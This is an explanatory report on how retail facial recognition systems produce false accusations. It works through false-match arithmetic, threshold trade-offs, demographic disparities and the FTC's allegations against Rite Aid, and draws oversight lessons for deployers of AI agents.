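# Oversight failures in retail facial recognition and their lessons for deployers of AI agents

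## How does facial recognition in a shop work, and where can it go wrong?

Shops use facial recognition to guard against theft and violence. Cameras film people as they come in, and software compares each face with a list of people the shop suspects of earlier offences. If a visitor closely resembles someone on the list, the system alerts an employee, who may then watch the visitor, order them out or call the police. Sometimes the visitor has done nothing wrong, and the mistake may lie in the software, in the list, or in how staff responded to the alert.

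A *deployer* and a *vendor* share the work. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system on people, here usually a retailer. The vendor is the company that supplies the system or runs it for the deployer.

Much of the public evidence on such mistakes comes from five cases. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on the technology in December 2023 to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, though it said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023). In March 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, closed an investigation of Facewatch, a British vendor that sends alerts to its client shops. The ICO's deputy commissioner, Bonner (2023), warned that the decision was "not a blanket approval".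 The hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 Australian stores for a period between 2018 and 2021. In March 2026, a tribunal upheld parts of a ruling against it by the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). A separate ruling of August 2025 against Kmart's Australian stores is still under review, with hearings due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group, ran a trial in 25 supermarkets from February to September 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* found that the trial complied with the country's Privacy Act.

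These cases are relevant to anyone who deploys an *AI agent*, though none of them involves one. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions through software, with limited human direction. Much like the retailers, a bank that lets an agent freeze suspicious accounts has bought a system from a vendor, used it on people who never asked for it, and left an employee to catch its mistakes. But regulators have already obtained contracts, staff instructions and alert counts from some of the retailers, so outsiders can trace where the errors went. An agent may also act without waiting for a person in the guard's role, so the comparison could understate the risks of agents.

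### One visit, step by step

Facial recognition in a shop starts with a *watchlist*, the database of faces against which the software compares each visitor. An *enrolment* is one person's entry on the watchlist, or the act of adding it. Staff use whatever pictures they can get. In its court complaint against Rite Aid, the FTC (2023) lists security camera stills, employees' phone photographs and pictures of driving licences. With each picture, the company kept a note of the alleged behaviour and, if known, the person's name and year of birth.

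Suppose a woman comes in to buy milk. A camera at the entrance sends live video to the software, which finds her face and extracts its features. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition QA briefing* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement in British shops. The features are typically a string of numbers that looks nothing like a face, because its only purpose is to let an algorithm compare one face with another, as the regulator explains in ICO's *Biometric recognition*. A string stored for later reference is called a *template*, and the watchlist holds at least one for every enrolled person.

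The software then compares the woman's numbers with every template on the watchlist. This is harder than the check at a passport gate, which compares a traveller with a single photograph to see whether they are the same person. If the watchlist holds 5,000 templates, the software makes 5,000 comparisons when she comes in for milk, and none of the templates is of her.

Each comparison yields a similarity score, an estimate of how alike the two strings are. The software cannot look for an identical string, because two pictures of the same person never produce exactly the same numbers. Somebody therefore has to set a *threshold*, the similarity score above which the system sends an *alert*, a message telling staff that a visitor appears to match an enrolment.

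Suppose a shop's system scores the similarity between faces from 0 to 1 and alerts a guard when any score reaches 0.90. A woman who isn't on the watchlist scores below 0.60 against almost everyone on it, but 0.92 against a shoplifter with a similar face, so the guard gets an alert. A threshold of 0.95 would have prevented this false match, but it would also have missed a real shoplifter who came in wearing a cap and scored 0.93. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error. The ICO warns organisations not to treat the result of a comparison as fact, and notes that a lower threshold raises the chance that an accepted match is between two different people.

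Guards' phone alerts vary by system. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid's alerts usually showed the stored picture and the new one side by side with an instruction but no score, so the employee could not tell a near-certain match from a marginal one. According to Facewatch's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, the company's alerts include a percentage score, a gallery of images, the type of offence and any warning marker, such as violence.

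The next step is *human review*, in which a person checks the system's output before anyone acts on it. At Foodstuffs, two employees had to verify each match before deciding how to respond, according to Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future facial recognition technology in New Zealand*. Facewatch leaves the decision to the person who receives the alert, who can see the visitor and press "no match". Rite Aid told its employees to follow the instruction attached to the enrolment if they believed the match was accurate. The FTC alleges that for most enrolments this instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant going up to the person, asking them to leave, and calling the police if they refused.

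### Who does what

In the simplest arrangement, the vendor supplies the software, and the deployer picks the stores, enrols people, writes the instructions, trains the staff and confronts the customers. The two often set the match threshold together. According to the FTC, Rite Aid chose its threshold in consultation with its vendors. One of those vendors had disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification in its contract.

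Facewatch takes on much more. A client shop reports a suspect with a formal witness statement. Facewatch then reviews the report, holds the database, runs the comparison and applies a second algorithm before it sends an alert. It also describes itself as the data controller, the party legally responsible for the personal data it processes. The shop's employee still assesses the alert and deals with the shopper.

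Facewatch runs a shared national watchlist, so one business can receive an alert about a person whom another business enrolled (ICO, 2023). According to Facewatch, clients can view only the incidents they uploaded themselves. An employee may therefore confront someone over a theft in another company's shop with only a picture and an offence type to go on, because the employee cannot look at the evidence. Foodstuffs kept a separate watchlist for each store, which at least makes it more likely that someone there remembers the incident.

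A retailer keeps its duties even when it buys a fuller service. In its *Factsheet Facial recognition technology and privacy*, Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, tells organisations that have a third party operate the system to use the contract to secure compliance with privacy law. A contract can settle who pays for a mistake but does less to settle who notices it, because the vendor sees images and scores while the deployer's staff see the person.

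### Three ways to accuse an innocent person

A *false match* is an alert that links a visitor to someone else who is enrolled. For example, the woman buying milk resembles a shoplifter, her score is above the threshold, and the guard who compares the two pictures confirms the match.

A *mistaken enrolment* happens when staff put an innocent person on the watchlist, and the software then matches that person correctly. Suppose a man pays for a drill at the counter, then walks back past the shelves on his way out. A manager watching the video that evening misses the payment, sees him leave with the drill and enrols him. When he returns a fortnight later, the alert identifies him correctly, but he is accused of a theft he didn't commit. Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* reports a real accusation in Cardiff over an alleged earlier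 theft, and attributes it to human error rather than a wrong alert.

An *approach to the wrong person* happens when staff confront someone other than the visitor who set off the alert. For example, the system correctly alerts staff to an enrolled man in a red jacket, but he has turned down an aisle by the time the guard reaches the door, and the guard confronts another customer in a red jacket. Sainsbury's, the British supermarket chain, gave this kind of explanation after its staff ejected an innocent shopper, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026).

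All three may feel the same to the shopper, because a stranger says they are barred and does not say why. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes how hard it is for wrongly accused British shoppers to learn who was to blame. But the remedies differ. Better pictures or a higher threshold would reduce false matches but would not help the man with the drill. He needs somebody to check the evidence before enrolling him, and a quick way off the list afterwards. The customer by the bread needs a guard who looks at the picture again before speaking.

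An accuracy figure for the software covers only false matches. SecurityBrief UK reports that Facewatch puts its "operational accuracy" at 99.98 per cent before an alert goes to the retailer. No guard has approached anyone by then, so the figure cannot include approaches to the wrong person. Comparing two faces also cannot show whether the enrolled person stole anything.

A shop can accuse innocent people even when every facial recognition alert correctly identifies the visitor as the person enrolled. In a hypothetical year, a chain receives 1,000 alerts, all of them correct matches. Thirty of the alerts are for people whom staff enrolled by mistake, and in ten others the guard stops a bystander. The chain has therefore accused forty innocent people.

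Even for false matches, a percentage means little without knowing what it is a percentage of. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software scores as a match. *Alert precision* is the share of alerts in which the visitor is the enrolled person. A system can have a very low false match rate and still have poor alert precision, because it makes an enormous number of comparisons and very few visitors are on the list.

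Official terms have the same gap. In *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, a British government document, an alert is "true" when the two images show the same person, and "confirmed" only after someone has engaged with the individual and established their identity. Confirmation is a stricter standard than comparing pictures on a screen, but the alert for the man with the drill would still meet it, because he is the person in the picture, and a careful identity check would only make the guard more confident.

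### Why head office sees so few of the errors

Complaints are the obvious way for a company to learn that it has accused innocent people, but shoppers have to know what to complain about. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not tell customers about its system and instructed employees not to reveal it. In Australia, the consumer group CHOICE brought the use of facial recognition at Kmart and Bunnings to public attention in 2022, according to its article *Kmart’s facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules*. The tribunal later let stand a finding that Bunnings had not properly notified its customers, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*. Facewatch requires its clients to display signs. A sign at the entrance helps, but a man stopped by a guard may still not know that an alert sent the guard to him. He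 may put it down to rudeness or prejudice and complain about the guard, without challenging the enrolment that triggered the alert.

A guard also sees only one alert at a time, so a wrong one looks like an isolated oddity. The guard's phone may not show that the same blurred photograph is setting off alerts in dozens of other branches. Many errors don't look like errors, because an innocent person who leaves quietly, out of embarrassment or fear, behaves as a shoplifter might. Mistaken enrolments are the hardest to spot from the records, because the system counts another correct match each time the wrongly enrolled person returns.

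Someone could still count the wrong alerts if staff recorded what became of each one. According to the FTC, Rite Aid's first system had no way to record this, and the company set up no procedure of its own. Where staff can mark an alert as wrong, the count depends on busy people doing so afterwards and on how many visitors they speak to. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* points out that Foodstuffs' staff spoke to only half of the people who generated alerts, so nobody knows how many of the other matches staff would have found to be wrong.

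Without a total count of wrong alerts, the controls that a careful deployer would want do not work. One is *escalation*, which means passing a doubt, complaint or error to someone with authority to correct it or halt the system. A branch manager who apologises and gives a shopper a voucher may settle the complaint without head office ever learning of it. Another is a *stop rule*, a condition, fixed in advance, under which the deployer switches off an enrolment, a site or the whole system. A rule such as "remove any enrolment after three wrong alerts" only works if someone counts the wrong alerts across every shop that receives them.

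## Why does a system that is rarely wrong still flag many innocent people?

A shop's facial recognition software can be wrong in only one comparison in a million and still lead a guard to pursue an innocent person every day. The number of false alerts depends on the number of visitors and the size of the watchlist, as well as the software's accuracy.

### Two false alerts a day

Suppose 2,000 people visit a shop each day and its watchlist holds 1,000 enrolments, with one template each. The software makes 2,000 × 1,000 = 2 million comparisons a day. If the false match rate is one in a million, the shop should expect about two false alerts a day, or roughly 700 a year. With V visitors, N enrolments and a false match rate of f, the expected number is about

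V × N × f

This slightly overcounts, because a visitor who resembles two enrolled people is still only one innocent person. The exact version starts from the chance that a single comparison with a stranger correctly produces no match, which is 1 − f. A visitor gets past the whole list only if all N comparisons go that way. If the comparisons are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the probability of this is (1 − f)^N. The expected number of innocent visitors flagged is therefore

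V × (1 − (1 − f)^N)

For this shop, the exact formula gives 1.999. The short formula works well whenever N × f is far below 1.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of facial recognition. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) sets out both formulas and applies the short one to a casino. With 500 known cheats on the list, 10,000 visitors a day and a false match rate of one in a million, the casino should expect five false alerts a day.

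Two false alerts among 2,000 visitors can be a large share of all alerts, because very few enrolled people come in. Suppose four do, and the software detects 90% of them. The guard then gets an average of 3.6 correct alerts and 2 false ones a day, so alert precision is 3.6/5.6, or 64%. More than a third of the alerts point to the wrong person, even though the software scored 99.9999% of its comparisons correctly and 99.9% of innocent visitors walked in without triggering an alert. On a day when no enrolled person comes in, every alert is false, however good the software is.

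If the shop joins a scheme that shares a list of 20,000 people across many stores, it will get about 40 false alerts a day with the same visitors and software. If the same four enrolled people come in, precision drops to about 8%. A longer list should also catch more real offenders, but the shop would need 80 enrolled visitors a day, not four, to bring precision back to 64%. Listing a shoplifter from a town 300 miles away adds 2,000 comparisons a day, even though that person may never visit the shop.

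In *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts* (Salivio, 2026), Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, argues for sharing by saying that retailers outside the company's network miss "more than half of all alerts". The extra alerts would be a benefit if they are correct, but a longer list can also produce more false alerts, so the number of alerts alone doesn't show whether sharing helps.

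### What a higher threshold costs

The usual way to offset the extra false alerts from a longer list is to raise the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, measured the downside for one system in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). In 2022, 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, most of them about ten times. The laboratory later ran the video through the Corsight software against a list of about 180,000 police custody photographs, then scaled down the number of false alerts to estimate how many a list of 18,000 would produce.

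The first three columns below give its results. The last two apply those results to the shop with 2,000 visitors a day, four of whom are enrolled.

| Threshold | Enrolled people detected | Chance of a false alert per innocent visitor | False alerts a day | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 2.4 | 61% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 1.1 | 78% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 0.4 | 91% |
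| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.1 | 97% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 would prevent about 2.3 false alerts a day, but the system would miss one more enrolled visitor every three or four days. That seems worthwhile for ordinary shoplifting, though a manager might hesitate if the missed visitor had previously attacked a cashier.

At threshold 55, these results imply a false match rate of roughly one in 100 million, a hundred times lower than the one in a million in the worked example. But the laboratory used posed custody photographs, while Rite Aid also enrolled people from security camera stills and phone pictures. The result at 55 is also based on only seven false alerts.

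The College of Policing suggests in its guidance for British police that most deployments should produce no more than one false alert per 1,000 people, which is the rate in the worked example. It also explains that a force can measure its detection rate only by sending known people past the camera and counting how many the system finds. A shop that has never done this does not know whether it catches 90% of enrolled visitors or 50%.

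Precision can be very high in practice. Of 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25, 2,067 (99.5%) were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had earlier counted matches from the force's first deployment onwards and found that 85% were false. Neither figure applies to shops, which have different watchlists, cameras and thresholds. Foodstuffs is one of the few retailers to have counted its own errors, which it did in its New Zealand trial.

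### Lookalikes and bad photographs

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, but in practice false alerts cluster on particular people. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from just three volunteers, and the 48 at threshold 45 came from 27. Seven independent errors in nearly 4,000 walks would probably have involved seven different people.

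A shop that gets two false alerts a day may be flagging the same two regular customers each time, because they resemble people on its list. Relatives of people on the list are an obvious risk, since they look alike and often live near the same shops. About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins and another 2.4% are fraternal twins, according to *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST researcher (Grother, 2026).

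Bad photographs can also raise the number of false matches. Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of head angles, lighting, sharpness and resolution within which the software works as expected. Outside that range, a face only 32 by 24 pixels in size can score highly against a stranger, and a turned head raises the rates of both false matches and misses.

A single bad enrolment can therefore cause more false alerts than the rest of the list combined. Suppose 999 of the shop's enrolments each have a false match rate of one in a million, but one blurred image falsely matches one visitor in 500. That image produces four false alerts a day, twice as many as all the others together. The manager could not tell from the system's average rate which picture to delete. *Facial Recognition Technology*, a report by the US National Academies, accordingly says that any measurement of accuracy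 must come with an account of how the photographs were taken.

Some software does not fit the formula. NIST notes that certain algorithms adjust each score based on the other faces on the list, or arrange the templates in a structure that lets them skip most comparisons. With some of these, the chance of a false alert stays roughly constant as the list grows, so a list of 20,000 need not produce 40 false alerts a day. A retailer can find out which kind it has only by testing that product with lists of different lengths.

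### What is 99.98% a percentage of?

According to Salivio, Facewatch's 99.98% figure applies after two algorithms and a human verifier have checked a match. Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* also attributes the figure to two algorithms plus human review. The figure therefore describes software and staff together and is not the software's false match rate.

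Facewatch's website also gives its accuracy as 99.87% "in live conditions" on one page and 99.97% for humans and AI combined on another. None of these statements gives the number of errors or cases examined, or names an outside tester. The 99.98% may come from an internal review, since Facewatch keeps all alerts for seven days so that its own analysts can check them for accuracy, according to its privacy notice. If so, Facewatch was assessing its own accuracy, and its analysts were judging whether two pictures showed the same person.

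The number of innocent people flagged depends heavily on what the 99.98% figure is a share of. The most natural reading is that 99.98% of alerts name the right person. Biometric Update reports that Facewatch sent 49,372 alerts in October 2025, so about 10 of them would have been wrong. *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*, also from Biometric Update, reports 516,739 alerts for the whole year, of which about 100 would have been wrong.

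The result is much worse if instead 99.98% of innocent visitors pass without a false alert, because one in 5,000 would set one off. A thousand shops with 2,000 visitors a day each would produce about 12,400 false alerts in a month, a quarter of the October total.

The figure is very unlikely to be a rate per comparison. An error rate of 0.02% per comparison would give the shop with 1,000 enrolments about 360 false alerts a day. Four such shops would produce more alerts than Facewatch's entire network, which averaged 1,415 a day in 2025.

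*Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) reports that Fisher has called mistakes "extremely rare" and attributed the publicised ones to human error. If the 99.98% is a share of alerts, he is right about false matches. But the figure covers only false matches, so it cannot support a claim about mistakes in general. Facewatch's certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, cannot support that claim either. *Facewatch gains responsible AI certification for retail facial recognition platform* (Biometric Update) describes the certification as covering risk processes and human oversight.

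According to its privacy notice, Facewatch sends an alert only if the similarity is at least 99% or one of its analysts considers the faces a match. An employee could easily mistake 99% similarity for a 99% chance that the person is the thief. NIST warns against this reading because a similarity score is not a probability and each developer chooses its own scale.

Even a clearly defined figure from a test can mislead when applied to a shop. Facewatch has named SAFR as its primary algorithm. On a public set of face photographs, SAFR reports an accuracy of 99.687%, a precision of 99.897% and a recall (the share of genuine matches found) of 96.66%. The test used over 1 million pairs showing the same person and over 10 million pairs showing different people. These results are consistent with about 1,000 of the 10 million pairs of different people being wrongly matched, a false match rate of one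 in 10,000.

About one pair in eleven in that test was a genuine match, compared with only four in 2 million comparisons in the hypothetical shop. At the same threshold, the shop would get about 190 false alerts a day, and precision would fall from 99.9% to 2%. A competent vendor would use a much stricter threshold in a shop, but then the published figures would no longer describe the system in use.

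### What NIST's current tests show

The best software is now very good at finding a person who is on the list. Grother put a 2004 portrait into a database of 12 million other people and searched for that person with ten algorithms. The algorithms ranked the right person first, with a high score, even when the search used a 2014 photograph with the head turned 90 degrees from the camera.

Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the leading vendors are also close together in accuracy, and newcomers can catch up fast. In *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, Singal (2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose sharply in the rankings in September. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it cut its errors by more than 40% in a year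 on NIST's visa and border test.

Most of this is not relevant to the typical shopper. Grother states in his talk that a face search will succeed 100% of the time under certain conditions, one of which is that the person is in the database. Nearly everyone who walks into a shop is not in it, so for them a search succeeds when nobody in the database scores above the threshold.

NIST publishes separate rankings of facial recognition software for two uses. One ranking suits detectives who look through a list of the closest candidates. The other applies a high threshold and suits automated systems in which false positives must be rare. A shop that alerts guards when a match scores above a threshold is closer to the second use, so a vendor's first place in the detectives' ranking is weak evidence of how many customers its software would wrongly flag.

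Critics also doubt that any benchmark shows how a system performs in the street. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* points out that an evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory included too few people aged 12 to 18 and none under 12, although police have stopped schoolchildren. NIST concedes that its images cannot cover every kind of poor photograph, but replies that the software can produce high false match rates for some groups even with good photographs.

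### Who gets the false alerts

The best-known study of those differences dates from 2019, and the software has changed a great deal since. In that study, NIST found higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young. Exceptions included some algorithms developed in Asia and some built for searching lists. Facewatch has cited SAFR as one of the exceptions and written that racial bias is "pretty much eliminated" in modern algorithms.

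NIST's newer results support a narrower claim, that some developers have largely fixed the disparity between groups while others have not. Its December 2025 slides report searches with 858,098 good-quality photographs against a database of about 350,000 people, divided by sex and four regions of birth. With one algorithm, East Asian women set off false alerts about 200 times as often as Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

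Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to err. Adjusting for this leaves a gap of roughly 60-fold per comparison. Age can widen the differences. At a single threshold, one algorithm wrongly matched about one in 72 pairs of photographs among Nigerian women over 65, compared with one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35.

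An average false match rate can therefore hide the fact that some groups are wrongly flagged far more often than others. Suppose 200 of the shop's 2,000 daily visitors belong to a group with a false match rate ten times everyone else's. Those 200 people, a tenth of the visitors, would account for more than half of the false alerts.

The makeup of the watchlist also affects who is wrongly flagged, because the software mostly confuses people with others of the same sex and background. In NIST's data, false matches between people from different groups were generally at least ten times rarer than those between people from the same group. If a shop's list is mainly young Black men, innocent young Black men will get most of its false alerts, even with software that treats every group alike.

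The National Physical Laboratory's results follow the same pattern at low thresholds. At threshold 40, with the full list of 180,000, about 10% of Black women's walks past the camera led to a false alert, compared with 0.2% for white women. At 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and judged the software equitable, but the test produced only seven false alerts, from three people, none of them white, so it could have detected only a very large difference.

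NIST advises deployers to set the threshold for whichever group has the highest rate of false alerts. Based on the laboratory's figures, with a list of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, Black women would face a false alert about once in 375 passes, well above the police ceiling of one in 1,000. Raising the threshold to 55 would reduce that to about one in 1,200, though this estimate is based on a single volunteer. It would also lower the share of enrolled people detected from 91.7% to 89.3%.

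## How did Rite Aid miss thousands of false matches?

Rite Aid used facial recognition in its American pharmacies from October 2012 to July 2020, according to Fortune (2023). In the last eight months of that period, employees marked thousands of alerts as false matches, and some enrolments set off alerts on opposite coasts within a day. Each employee saw only a few odd alerts, and the company kept the system running. The FTC says Rite Aid missed the problem because it neither tested the software nor tracked its errors.

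Most of the public evidence comes from the complaint that the FTC (2023) filed in federal court on 19 December 2023. No court has weighed the allegations in it, because the FTC announced a settlement the same day. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Rite Aid neither admits nor denies them. The allegations are unusually specific. The FTC quotes Rite Aid's internal presentations and messages to vendors, and it gives counts of alerts. But the FTC chose the examples, and it does not say how many alerts correctly identified a shoplifter.

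In its statement on the settlement, Rite Aid described the system as a "pilot program" in a "limited number of stores" and pointed out that it had stopped using the technology before the FTC began to investigate. It rejected the allegations as a whole without addressing any of the figures. But the system ran for nearly eight years, and the FTC describes a pilot in a small number of stores followed by an expansion. A Reuters investigation counted 200 stores, according to beSpacific's *Rite Aid deployed facial recognition systems in hundreds of U.S. stores*. That count is consistent with the FTC's description of "over 130" stores as a majority of those with the technology.

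### A watchlist built for size

Bitzionis (2020), summarising the Reuters investigation, identifies Rite Aid's two facial recognition vendors as FaceFirst and, from 2018, DeepCam. The FTC does not name them. Most of the stores with the system were in and around eleven cities, including New York, Philadelphia, Detroit, Los Angeles and Seattle.

The watchlist held at least tens of thousands of people, whom Rite Aid called "persons of interest". They included people the company suspected of crimes in its stores and people in police lookout bulletins. Rite Aid trained its security employees to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely. It compared customers even with people enrolled thousands of miles away.

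Each enrolment carried an instruction for employees, usually "Approach and Identify". Others told them to observe the person and offer customer service, or to escort a pharmacy patient to the counter. A "911 Alert" told them to call the police and report a potentially violent or dangerous person, so a false match to an enrolment with that alert could bring the police to somebody who had come in for a prescription.

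### Alerts on both coasts

The simplest warning sign was the distance between the store that enrolled a person and the store that received the alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the software sent over 5,000 alerts to stores more than 100 miles from the enrolling store. Distance alone does not prove an error, because shoplifters travel and move house, but the FTC reports that the rate of false alerts for distant enrolments frustrated employees.

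The timing of alerts is stronger evidence of false matches. In the same eight months, over 2,000 alerts matched the same enrolment as another alert at a distant store, so close in time that one person could not plausibly have caused both. At least one of the conflicting alerts was almost certainly wrong in each case. If the 2,000 alerts formed simple pairs, at least 1,000 were false matches, and there may have been more because both alerts in a pair could be wrong.

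Between February and July 2020, one picture from a Los Angeles store set off more than 30 alerts in New York City and Philadelphia, each within 24 hours of an alert in California. A person could fly across the country in that time, but hardly any customer would do so 30 times in six months.

A few enrolments caused a large share of the trouble. The FTC describes four of them in detail.

| Where staff made the enrolment | Alerts | Where the alerts came from | What staff did or recorded |
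|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx, New York, May 2020 | Over 1,000 by July 2020 | Over 99% in or near Los Angeles | Recorded an outcome for under 3%, always "Bad Match" |
| Near Seattle, November 2019 | Hundreds from December 2019 to July 2020 | Over half in or near New York City, a quarter around Los Angeles, under 10% in or near Seattle | Recorded no outcome for most; chose "Bad Match" for over three quarters of the rest |
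| Norfolk, Virginia, November 2019 | Hundreds from December 2019 to July 2020 | Mostly in or near Detroit, New York City and Philadelphia | Recorded no outcome for most, but over 100 "Bad Matches" |
| Not stated | Over 900 in five days | Over 130 stores from coast to coast | Took action several times, including asking customers to leave |

The enrolment in the last row produced about 180 alerts a day. If 200 stores each had 500 visitors a day, the software matched roughly one visitor in 550 to the same face. That is close to the rate for the blurred picture in the earlier worked example, which matched one visitor in 500.

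The Bronx enrolment produced a thousand alerts between mid-May and July 2020, nearly 5% of all the alerts Rite Aid's system sent in that period. The total was therefore a little over 20,000. The watchlist held at least 20,000 people, so the average enrolment produced about one alert or fewer. Anyone who sorted the enrolments by number of alerts would have found the Bronx one at or near the top.

The same total also helps explain why the stores did not raise the alarm. 20,000 alerts across about 200 stores in seven to eleven weeks is one or two per store per day. An employee in Los Angeles might have seen the Bronx picture several times and thought it odd. The Bronx store that had uploaded the picture would have seen almost none of the resulting alerts, because fewer than about ten came from outside the Los Angeles area.

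The FTC does not explain why a picture from the Bronx matched people almost only around Los Angeles. If the person in the picture simply looked like many other people, there should have been false alerts in New York too, so the cameras, lighting or settings in the Los Angeles stores may have contributed. If they did, a test in the Bronx would not have revealed the problem.

Distance and timing expose only some false matches. If the software mistook a Bronx customer for a Bronx shoplifter, the alert would look normal in the records. The 5,000 distant alerts and the 2,000 implausible ones also overlap to an unknown extent, so adding them would not give the total number of Rite Aid's errors.

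### Nobody asked how accurate the software was

Rite Aid had at least three good opportunities to measure the software's accuracy before relying on it. According to the FTC, it did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the product. It then ran a pilot in a few stores, where counting wrong alerts would have taken little effort, but did not measure how often they occurred. When it moved to the second vendor, it again neither sought nor received test results, though by then it knew or should have known that the first system produced numerous false matches.

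Both vendors had warned that the software could be wrong. The first included a disclaimer in its contract and a notice on at least some alerts that "the entire risk" as to quality and performance lay with the user. The second labeled each result in its alerts a "PROBABLE match" and added "Discretion is advised." A vendor that refuses to vouch for its software's accuracy leaves the deployer to measure it, but Rite Aid didn't do so. It may have read the warnings as routine legal wording, since software companies often disclaim responsibility for their products.

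Rite Aid also seems to have given little thought to what a wrong alert would do to a customer. After the pilot, an internal presentation recommended expanding the programme and listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". The FTC notes that the presentation left out harms to customers such as severe distress, being unable to buy what they needed, or wrongful arrest. It argues that Rite Aid could have foreseen these harms because it instructed employees to call the police on some of the people the software flagged.

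The risk of publicity also ended the programme. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid stopped only after it learned that press coverage was imminent, and Fortune also credits the Reuters investigation. This suggests that customer complaints had not been enough. Rite Aid says it stopped before the FTC's investigation, which is consistent with this account because Reuters investigated first.

### Bad pictures went onto the list anyway

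Rite Aid's written rules for enrolment pictures required even light across the whole face, both ears equally visible, eyes in line with the tops of the ears, a neutral expression and no glasses. The first vendor had told the company that an enrolment was "not useful" without a good photograph.

The image requirements are close to those for a passport photograph, and pictures of people caught stealing rarely meet them. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid regularly enrolled pictures of people who were looking away, wearing hats or glasses, or partly hidden. One employee told a vendor that most of the pictures added to the watchlist from the facial recognition cameras were of inadequate quality. The cameras did not adjust to changes in daylight, and many of the incidents happened at night, when the pictures were worst.

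The picture standards also conflicted with the training, which told employees to enrol as many people as possible. An employee with a blurred still of a suspected thief could follow the standards and leave the person off the list, or follow the training and upload the still. Nothing in the FTC's account suggests that anyone at Rite Aid reliably stopped such uploads.

A Rite Aid executive once told a vendor that an enrolment uploaded earlier the same day had already caused "dozens of false alerts". The enrolment carried an instruction to contact the police. This passage of the complaint is damaging because it suggests that someone senior understood the harm a single bad picture could do. The FTC does not say what happened to that enrolment, but it alleges that Rite Aid kept others active after they had produced numerous false matches.

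### What employees did with an alert

Rite Aid relied on store employees to catch the software's mistakes. Its policy called for about one to two hours of training before anyone used the system, but in nearly all cases the company did not check or record that employees had received it. The training materials mainly covered how to use the app and add people to the watchlist, and they mentioned false matches briefly or not at all. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never taught any employee how to compare two faces, how to judge whether a picture was good enough to compare, or how bias can affect the comparison.

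Some people who used the system had no authorisation and so no training. Rite Aid knew this in part because customers had complained.

Even an attentive employee had little information for judging a match, since the alerts generally left out the similarity score. Rite Aid did not require anyone to check identification before ordering a person out. It did tell employees to call out the enrolled person's name first, a weak test that at least gave an innocent customer a chance to say "that's not me". But by July 2020 most enrolments had no name. Employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of an alert for a nameless enrolment.

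The milder instructions did not reliably protect customers either. When an alert told employees to observe the person or offer customer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing. In the Norfolk case, employees barred people from stores when they had been instructed to do something less severe. Rite Aid's records contradicted any assumption it may have made that a cautious instruction would limit the damage from a false match.

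### Two thirds of alerts had no recorded outcome

The second vendor's software let employees "resolve" an alert by recording what had happened, for example that it was a "Bad Match" or that they had asked the person to leave. Rite Aid's policy required employees to resolve every alert, but the company did not enforce it. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees left about two thirds of alerts unresolved.

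The missing two thirds make it impossible to calculate alert precision. Suppose a chain sends 9,000 alerts and employees resolve 3,000 of them, marking 1,000 as bad matches and 2,000 as good ones. Precision was 89% if the other 6,000 alerts were all correct and 22% if they were all wrong. A system with 89% precision might be useful and one with 22% indefensible, but the chain can't tell from its records which it has.

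The unresolved alerts may not have resembled the resolved ones. Employees may have skipped the form when a match was obviously wrong and they had nothing further to do, or after confronting somebody, when they were busy or embarrassed. For the Bronx enrolment, they recorded outcomes for about 30 of more than 1,000 alerts. All 30 were bad matches, so most of the rest very likely were too, but the location of the alerts is better evidence of that than the 30 forms.

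The FTC concludes that Rite Aid had "no way" to assess the accuracy of the system in use. This is right about the overall error rate, but the company could still have detected suspicious alerts. The FTC found thousands of them in those eight months by looking at where and when alerts occurred, even though most had no recorded outcome.

### Who the errors fell on

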